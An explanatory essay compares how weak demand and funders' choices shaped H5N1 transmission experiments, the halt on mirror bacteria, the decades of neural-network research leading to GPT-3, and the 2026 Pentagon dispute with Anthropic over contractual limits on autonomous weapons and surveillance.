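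Supporters of the experiments argued that health officials could now watch for similar changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines before an outbreak. They added that proof of the danger might persuade governments to spend more on preparing for it. Critics replied that officials collected samples too slowly, and too few of them, to get much warning, and that the same genetic change can have different effects in different strains. They thought safer experiments could provide much of the same knowledge.

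Estimates of the risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this kind of work. This is an average that includes a small chance of an enormous disaster, not a prediction for a typical year. Fouchier factored in his own laboratory's precautions and calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

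Sales could not have settled the argument. Any benefit would go to everyone who avoided a pandemic, and the risk fell on people who had no say in the experiments. The researchers needed a funding agency that considered the question important, and they had one.

### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before paying for them. The government approved further H5N1 work at both laboratories under this framework.

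Accidents remained a concern. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse quote a Guardian report on a 2019 safety breach at a University of Wisconsin–Madison laboratory working with a lab-created H5N1 virus. The university released a possibly exposed worker from quarantine without consulting state health officials.

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* set the permanent rules. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or changing which species it infects. An independent panel can allow work that only might have such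 results, if it decides that the work falls outside the ban. The ban would very probably cover the 2011 bird flu experiments.

As of late 2026, the new system is not yet complete. Departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until they do and the reviews are in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

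SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Tuberculosis is an odd target, since it spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

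The government enforces the ban through its funding. A university that takes federal money for biology must look for and report dangerous work that others fund, and it can lose federal funding for up to five years if it breaks the rules. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would require a new law.

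### The idea of a mirror bacterium

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life almost always uses the same form of each. For example, natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, while natural DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports expert estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years.

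The danger arises because living things recognise molecules partly by their shape. Immune systems might not detect a mirror bacterium, many antibiotics would not work on it, and the viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not attack it. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origin of life, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that normal bacterial viruses could not infect it.

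McCarty and Moorhouse imagine a single mirror cell whose descendants increase by only 10 per cent a day. With nothing to limit them, there would be more than 10<sup>30</sup> after two years, roughly as many as all the bacteria on Earth. Real bacteria would run short of food well before that. Early mirror bacteria would probably also be weak, because they could not digest many of the nutrients that ordinary cells use. But they could live on some molecules that have no left- or right-handed form, and scientists might later engineer hardier versions.

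### Curiosity and a grant

In February 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American funder of basic research, gathered about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists for four days to suggest ambitious projects. They settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended. Workshops like this one supported a $36 million NSF portfolio on synthetic cells and on how cells control their genes (Osowski, 2019, *Unlikely gathering of scientists generates extraordinary research team*).

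One grant went to Neal Devaraj of the University of California San Diego, Farren Isaacs of Yale and three colleagues. The university's announcement, Dillon's *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, gives its size as $4 million over four years, but McCarty and Moorhouse give $3 million. A copy of the award record on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists $2,814,014 for San Diego from September 2019 to August 2023. This supports the lower figure, although the university may have counted related money missing from the record.

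According to the record, the goal was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". It mentions possible drugs and materials, and the question of why life uses only one form of its molecules. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who shared the grant, was attracted by the science itself. She told Zimmer (2024) for the New York Times that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" and that a mirror cell would have been a second tree of life. She recalls it as a big puzzle that needed researchers from several fields in her contribution to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* in Issues in Science and Technology.

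NSF judges proposals by their intellectual merit and their wider benefits to society, so applicants have good reason to mention possible medicines but don't have to find a company that wants to make them. Ornes reports that China's National Natural Science Foundation and the German research ministry also paid for major projects in mirror biology. For several years, the lack of customers did not stop scientists from working toward mirror bacteria.

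### How the grant holders changed their minds

As early as 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, two chemists at Purdue University pointed out that escaped mirror organisms would have a built-in immunity to attack by ordinary life. Few biologists took this seriously, because a whole mirror organism seemed far away.

By 2019 mirror bacteria were closer to being built, but the people who might have noticed the danger worked in separate fields. Chemists didn't know how far biologists had come in building cells from scratch, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. Glass says no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was at the NSF workshop. The grant included work on ethics and risk, with a bioethics panel led by the sociologist John Evans. But Adamala writes that she began to speak out only after others had shown her evidence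 of the danger.

The warning began with another funder that did not expect sales, the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him.

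In late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of experts, including Adamala, tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. They failed, and in December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger was not real. At least four of the five researchers on the NSF grant signed the warning, as did Glass and several others who had spent decades working on synthetic life.

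Funders and international bodies responded fairly quickly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. However, 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet banned the work by law.

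### Ting Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is the best-known critic of a broad moratorium. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, calls it uncontroversial to prohibit anything that could endanger human health or the environment. But he objects to restricting research on mirror molecules to prevent the creation of an organism that he considers far beyond present science.

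Zhu's own work gives some idea of how far off mirror bacteria are. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 building blocks. Since 2016 it has also been trying to make a very simple mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that produces proteins, and in 2025 it was still years from success. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of components, and researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary living cell from its parts. Zhu suggests using the first ordinary cell built this way as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to build, so he thinks governments would still have time to write rules after that.

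Others question how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that it would compete badly with ordinary bacteria and probably not survive well. Zhu notes that some of the sugars in bacteria already vary in handedness, so the immune system might respond to a mirror bacterium more strongly than to isolated mirror proteins.

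The case for acting before Zhu's checkpoint depends on who would benefit from the earlier research. A physical scientist affiliated with the RAND Corporation argues in Issues in Science and Technology that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the expensive groundwork for a mirror organism, so legitimate laboratories should avoid doing it for them. An advisory board to the United Nations concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow more people to attempt it. If this is right, researchers could get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one faster than Zhu expects, because they would have learned so much on the way.

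Zhu is right that the evidence about mirror bacteria is incomplete, since none exist yet. But nobody can safely fill that gap by releasing them, and an outbreak could be impossible to reverse. It seems reasonable to ban creating them now and debate each step toward them separately. Many of the scientists involved already accept something like this. In slides published by the National Academies, Evans, Devaraj, Isaacs and two colleagues agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they want rules that allow useful research on mirror molecules.

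### Why one project stopped and the other did not

The warning about mirror bacteria came at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them. The main argument about the H5N1 experiments began after researchers had made the viruses. By then, the remaining decisions were whether to publish the results and allow more experiments, and later pauses in the research could not undo the discovery.

But an early warning wasn't enough by itself. The Purdue chemists published their warning about mirror life 32 years before the one in *Science*, and it changed very little. In 2004, seven years before the H5N1 results became public, an American expert committee had also recommended that institutions review experiments that would make pathogens more transmissible. The *Science* warning was far more detailed than the Purdue one, and it came partly from people who had been trying to build mirror life.

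Cost and difficulty probably mattered a lot. Two university laboratories could answer the H5N1 question with ordinary research grants, but making mirror bacteria would take much more. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) say that more than ten years of work may remain, but that a concerted effort and $500 million to $1 billion might shorten this. That is about 180 to 355 times the amount in the NSF award record. A few agencies could therefore prevent such an effort by refusing to fund it, at least for now. A determined state could still find the money, as the United States did for the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did for its secret biological weapons.

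Opponents of mirror bacteria also had less benefit to argue against. H5N1 was already killing people, and supporters of the bird flu experiments could plausibly claim that the work would help with the next pandemic. The clearest use for mirror bacteria is to produce mirror molecules for medicines, but chemists can already make many of those molecules without the bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that mirror bacteria appear to offer no substantial benefit that would justify the risk.

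The researchers who gave up mirror bacteria lost relatively little. The NSF award ended in August 2023, before they published their warning, and they could keep studying synthetic cells or mirror molecules. Fouchier and Kawaoka had built their laboratories around influenza, so a permanent ban on transmission experiments would have ended an important part of their work. Zhu's research depends directly on mirror molecules, and he opposes restrictions that would cover them. His arguments need careful examination because he has a stake in the outcome, but he also knows the practical obstacles better than most people who disagree with him.

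We cannot tell how much each of these differences contributed. The mirror-life halt is also hard to evaluate, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without it. It has ended several projects that aimed to make one, but we will not know for many years whether it can stop a researcher who is close to success.

### The effect of weak demand

Weak demand cannot explain why the two cases differed, since neither had customers. It also cannot explain why the grant holders gave up mirror bacteria. Demand was as weak in 2019, when they were eager to start, as in 2024, when they asked everyone to stop, but their view of the danger had changed. This fits AI Impacts' finding that strong norms among scientists can hold back a technology.

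Weak demand probably made the halt easier, though. No company had sales to lose, no patients were waiting for a treatment that only mirror bacteria could provide, and no investors were pressing the scientists to continue. If drug companies had been earning billions from mirror bacteria kept in sealed tanks, the same 38 scientists would have faced much stronger opposition and might have had trouble persuading researchers whose jobs depended on the product.

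Mirror molecules do have a promising market. They last longer in the body than natural ones and provoke a weaker immune response, which can be useful in a drug. Zhu writes that researchers are developing dozens of them as possible treatments for cancer, infections and other diseases, and that pharmaceutical companies have worked in the field for decades. At least one company already sells short strands of mirror DNA online. NSF has awarded $400,000 for work on mirror DNA at the University of New Mexico. The work's stated benefits include a better understanding of the threat from mirror life (NSF).

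The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Adamala and others would stop short of building one, because they think the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would then be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to build one because it could make mirror proteins for drug research much faster than chemistry can. If he is right about its value, drug companies may eventually pay for the component that people trying to prevent mirror bacteria most want to restrict.

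Mirror bacteria could be built even if the companies did not want them. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report behind the 2024 warning concluded that well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. Glass can even imagine a drug company deciding to build mirror life and promising to keep it contained. Demand for the medicines could make building it cheaper each year.

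## Neural networks before they made money

Drug companies that want mirror molecules may make mirror bacteria easier to build, even if they don't want the bacteria. Similarly, neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, had few paying customers for about 30 years, and they began to work well on chips that computer gamers had paid for.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw information, such as a photograph's pixel values, and each further layer adds a level of abstraction, as CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* describes it. The connections between units vary in strength. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the right ones and adjusts these strengths to reduce the error. The usual method for calculating the adjustments, back-propagation, became widely known in 1986.

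### Two governments ask what AI is for

British research on AI lost much of its support after 1973, and the usual explanation is a report by James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, had asked Lighthill to help it decide which AI projects to support. The council published his survey with replies from four other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, *Lighthill Report*, 1973).

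The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains that Lighthill saw tangible gains in factory automation and thought computers had helped psychology and neurology, but was far more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake. One of his technical complaints concerned theorem-proving programs. The possibilities they must consider multiply at every step, so if each step offers ten options, looking one step further takes ten times as much computing. Faster computers therefore helped much less than researchers had hoped.

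Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that these criticisms reflected a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to solving practical problems. Agar also shows that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. AI could pass Lighthill's test without commercial buyers, but it had to be useful to somebody, so a funder that doesn't care about sales can still require something very like demand.

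In 1982 Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, the main British centre. But in the same year two Cambridge professors advised the council to give Edinburgh a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities", which suggests that it had fallen behind. The lean period in Britain ended after about ten years, when the government began the £350 million Alvey programme, which included AI, in 1983. It did so largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing project.

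Geoffrey Hinton was a graduate student at Edinburgh when the report came out and was already working on neural networks. He later took research posts at Sussex and then in the United States. The cuts in Britain could not stop this research because other countries were willing to fund it.

American officials had begun asking similar questions. In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military use. It repealed the rule a year later, but the attitude persisted at DARPA, the department's agency for advanced research. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe how George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, made researchers explain what their work would achieve and how he would know they were making progress. He drastically cut research on speech recognition when it missed its targets. The share of DARPA's computing money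 that went to basic research fell from about 60 per cent at the start of the decade to 42 per cent by 1980.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA provided much more funding in the 1980s. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of computers that could see, understand speech and reason. The agency chose three military projects to "pull" the technology along: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years.

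Between 1983 and 1993 the programme spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence it promised. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they finished. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The naval system did better. By 1987 part of it was doing in 90 minutes work that usually took the Pacific Fleet's staff 15 hours. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system that recognised 1,000 spoken words with 95 per cent accuracy, although processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. The programme also helped prove that computers with thousands of processors working in parallel could be practical.

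The money fell well short of the plan in the middle years:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million | 28% |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million | 31% |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million | 32% |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million | 12% |

Over the four years, the programme received about a quarter less than planned, for reasons that had little to do with customers. The shortfall in 1985 came largely from moving some chip research to President Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress was trying to reduce the deficit, and DARPA's leaders preferred other projects, including an aerospace plane that took $100 million in 1987.

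AI then lost funding for a different reason. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the field lacked the basic ideas it needed. He compared its efforts to trying to row to the moon, which no number of rowers could achieve. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

### Expert systems lose their customers

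One part of AI did suffer from a lack of buyers. Expert systems are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, for example to diagnose an infection. In the early 1980s investors funded companies that sold these programs and companies that made Lisp machines, which were computers built to run AI programs. By the late 1980s the market for Lisp machines was collapsing because ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to replace them. The expert-system companies couldn't deliver products as quickly as their investors expected.

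DARPA paid Teknowledge, a company founded mostly by Stanford computer scientists, to develop a general tool for building expert systems. The tool was late and incomplete, and the company couldn't sell it. It was also written in Lisp, although General Motors, a major investor, was insisting on another programming language. When DARPA's money ran out, Teknowledge closed its research division and went back to consulting and custom software. DARPA meanwhile cut its spending on expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

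This is decent evidence for the commercial brake. Investors and customers lost interest, a company stopped its research, and the government, which had its own doubts, didn't step in. But the brake worked on expert systems, the main rival to neural networks. Schwartz was interested in neural networks and started funding them while cutting funding for the rest of AI. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, used a small neural network to steer NavLab, a self-driving van the university had developed with Strategic Computing money.

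Neither expert systems nor neural networks had much of a market in the 1990s, so demand cannot explain why neural networks later did so much better. They probably did better because they could learn from examples, and so benefited every time computers became cheaper, whereas people had to write an expert system's rules by hand, which stayed slow and expensive.

### A small group in Canada

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987. He has said he left the United States partly because the military funded so much of the AI research there. In Canada he had support from a government research council and from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments, foundations and private donors fund (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). According to Toronto Life, his laboratory had about ten students in the early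 2000s, when research funding was scarce and job offers from industry were scarcer.

Early neural networks had some commercial use, though not much. Tomi Poutanen, a former student of Hinton's, told The Logic that it took Hinton and his students 25 years to show that the theory could do something useful. But by the late 1990s, a network that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. The product had a narrow market, and it led few companies to invest in the method for other uses.

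In 2004 Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others started a CIFAR programme on how brains and machines learn. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) puts the programme's budget at half a million dollars a year, and others have given a figure about twice as high. Even the higher figure is only about $10 million over ten years, a hundredth of what Strategic Computing spent in a decade.

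CIFAR's money mainly brought the members together. Their university posts and other grants covered part of the cost of the research. Hinton told the University of Toronto that small, unofficial meetings before an annual conference in Vancouver had been very important, because the group could discuss unpublished ideas. The programme also ran a summer school, which began in 2005 with 28 participants.

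In 2006 Hinton published two papers on training a network one layer at a time, which University of Toronto Magazine credits with starting the modern era of the field. Members of the CIFAR programme, who had an interest in crediting it, later said that neural networks would inevitably have succeeded but that the programme brought uses such as speech recognition sooner. If they were right, a few million dollars of non-commercial funding made up for some of the delay caused by weak demand.

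### Two graphics cards

A result in the yearly Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge convinced most of the doubters in 2012. Programs had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, and were counted as correct if the right answer was among their five best guesses. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the next best entry's was 26.2 per cent. The team reached 15.3 per cent by averaging several networks, but a single network had an error rate of only about 18 per cent in their own tests.

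Krizhevsky trained each network for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which cost roughly $500 each. Nvidia sold these cards to people who wanted better-looking computer games. Drawing a game's images means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and so does training a neural network. Each card could theoretically do about 1.6 trillion calculations a second. In the late 1980s DARPA officials had proposed spending $30 million a year, rising to $110 million, to build computers that could do one trillion calculations a second.

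The Cray-1, a supercomputer introduced in 1976, had a peak speed of 160 million calculations a second. At that speed, a job that kept both graphics cards fully busy for five and a half days would take about 300 years. More funding and demand in the 1970s could not have solved this problem.

By the late 1990s, money could have made more difference. In 1996 the US government bought ASCI Red for roughly $50 million, mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It was the first computer to pass a trillion calculations a second on a standard test, and it might have been able to train a network like AlexNet in a few weeks. A government could therefore have afforded the computing about 15 years before a university laboratory could do the same training for $1,000.

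| | ASCI Red, 1996 | Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $50 million | About $1,000 |
| Peak speed | About 1 trillion calculations a second | About 3.2 trillion |
| Cost per trillion | About $50 million | About $300 |

On these figures, the cost of a given speed fell by a factor of about 160,000 in 16 years, or slightly more than half each year. The comparison is rough because the supercomputer had far more memory and calculated more precisely. But it is a real counterpart to the earlier invented example, in which a small laboratory had to wait and a state did not.

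Demand for games did far more to shorten that wait than demand for neural networks, which had very little effect. Weak demand could therefore have slowed neural networks only if people had also stopped buying games. Nvidia did make one important change for other users in 2007, when it released CUDA, software that let scientists program its graphics cards for general calculations. But it hoped to sell to scientists of every kind, and neural networks were a tiny part of that market.

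The training data also came from elsewhere. The contest used about 1.2 million photographs that people had put on the internet for their own reasons. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford collected the pictures and paid workers on an Amazon website to label them. Nobody could have collected so many photographs this easily in 1996, so a government with a supercomputer would still have needed another source.

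Strategic Computing had already shown how hard it is to predict which market will matter. Its founder, Robert Kahn, didn't foresee the importance of the personal computer when he was planning DARPA's computing research around 1980. Roland and Shiman write that companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research and development than the programme's $1 billion. A later version of the NavLab van used a laptop that had nothing to do with the programme.

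Companies noticed AlexNet at once. In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, which Hinton and his two students had started the year before, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*. The reported price was $44 million, several times what CIFAR had spent on the whole programme.

### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, developed AlphaGo. Go had been a famous challenge for AI because it has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was winning, and it improved by playing against itself.

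Hardly anyone would have paid much for a program that played Go better than any human. DeepMind offered a $1 million prize for a match against its Go program, AlphaGo, and gave the money to charity when AlphaGo won. DeepMind later estimated that more than 200 million people had watched. The match satisfied the researchers' curiosity and made Google look like the leader in AI. As with the first supersonic airliner, most of the prestige came from doing it first and in public. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017.

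Google could afford to fund AlphaGo because it made billions of dollars from advertising, so the project depended on commercial money even though it had no customers. Google also hoped the methods would be useful elsewhere, and announced in July 2016 that DeepMind's AI had cut the energy needed to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. Like a government, a profitable company can fund research that would never pay for itself, for as long as its managers think the prestige or the long-term prospects are worth the cost.

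### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders included Sutskever from the AlexNet team, the investor Sam Altman and the businessman Elon Musk. They said that not needing to earn a return would let them focus on benefiting humanity. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said the non-profit had received only about $130 million in donations.

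That was still much more than CIFAR had given Hinton's group, and for a few years it was enough. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget. It used some of its computing on programs that played the video game Dota 2 and, like AlphaGo, had no obvious customers.

OpenAI's work on language also depended on research done for another purpose. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a type of neural network designed mainly to improve machine translation. OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word in ordinary text. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which had learned from about 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It could also answer some questions and summarise articles without specific training for either task, though often badly.

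OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was one of the most capable language models in the world, and OpenAI, a charity, had built it without any customers.

### When donations were no longer enough

In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI, then a charity, created a company that could take money from investors. The charity kept control, and the first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in. OpenAI said it would need to spend billions of dollars in the coming years on computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It later said its leaders had realised in 2017 that they would need far more money than a charity could raise. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

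This change best marks when OpenAI came to need commercial money. OpenAI still had almost nothing to sell, so the money came from a private investor that hoped for future sales. The investment came about because OpenAI believed that larger models would be much more capable.

GPT-3, the next model, was a good test of that belief. OpenAI described it in May 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable values, such as connection strengths, which was more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, which would have taken the two graphics cards that trained AlexNet more than 3,000 years, even at full speed. In eight years, the equipment needed for the field's leading work had gone from something a student could buy to something only a large organisation could afford.

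But the large organisation that built GPT-3 did not have to be a company. Lambda, a company that rents out computers, estimated that the training run would cost at least $4.6 million at the cheapest rates then available. This leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it is less than a twentieth of what Strategic Computing received in 1987 alone, even before allowing for inflation. Any rich government could have paid for GPT-3 if its officials had thought of it and hired the right people. OpenAI's donations could also have covered that one run, but not a series of models, each much more expensive than the last, along with salaries that competed with Google's.

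In June 2020 OpenAI opened a service that let other companies send text to GPT-3 and receive its replies, and it began charging that autumn. OpenAI said selling the technology would help pay for its research. Customers used GPT-3 for tasks such as searching documents and writing advertisements, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for either.

A mass market took longer to appear. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on an improved relative of GPT-3, as a free "research preview". The staff expected only modest interest, but a million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that about 100 million used it in January 2023. That was more than two years after GPT-3 and nearly four years after GPT-2. Judged by sales in 2019, language models gave companies almost no reason to build a bigger one.

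## Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By 2026 the companies that make the leading language models had large commercial businesses, so they could afford to turn a customer away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so when the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The dispute is a good test of what a state does when a supplier refuses.

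### Weapons that select their own targets

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on warships can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a person might react too slowly. A drone that a pilot steers into a tank by video is not an autonomous weapon, and neither is one that keeps following a target its pilot has chosen.

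Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, allows them but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions and guard against unintended attacks. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Open Magazine's *THE CLAUDE WAR* (2026) points out that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

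Hardly any civilians want a weapon that picks its own targets, but they buy most of the parts, including small drones, cameras and chips that can run image-recognition software. Claude is also a commercial product. Private customers therefore pay for much of the technology behind an autonomous weapon, and a state only has to pay for the rest.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Human analysts decided what to do with the results, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it promised not to design AI for weapons.

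Project Maven continued without Google, whose contract had reportedly been worth about $9 million at first. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and had a new AI contract with the Pentagon by July.

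### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The July 2025 contracts went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company could receive up to $200 million to develop AI agents for military, intelligence and administrative work.

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and attack computer networks, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

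That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, although he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, the military may not spy on Americans but may analyse commercial data about them, such as location records, according to *U.S. Dept. of War Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces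 OpenAI*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) As models improve, the reliability objection should weaken, but the surveillance objection may grow stronger.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. This is a serious argument. Open Magazine says that if every contractor attached its own moral rules to military equipment, one could reject a surveillance operation while another refused to support a particular war. Commanders would also depend on an AI company for longer than on a rifle maker, because they may need its updates and technical help for years.

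The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it objected to accepting any limit beyond those in American law. If its statement was true, the two exceptions would have hindered it little in the short term. But officials can change their plans without telling a supplier, so the supplier has good reason to want the limits in writing.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over companies it needs for national defence.

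### The agreements with xAI and OpenAI

Hegseth was right that he had other vendors. xAI had agreed on 23 February, the day before the meeting, to let the military use its Grok models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. On the evening of 27 February, a few hours after Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks.

OpenAI said its contract had more safeguards than any other agreement for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), the company said the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct autonomous weapons. The models would run only on cloud servers, not on equipment in the field, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would work alongside government personnel. The cloud restriction may be the most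 useful safeguard, since a model in a data centre cannot guide a drone that has lost its connection.

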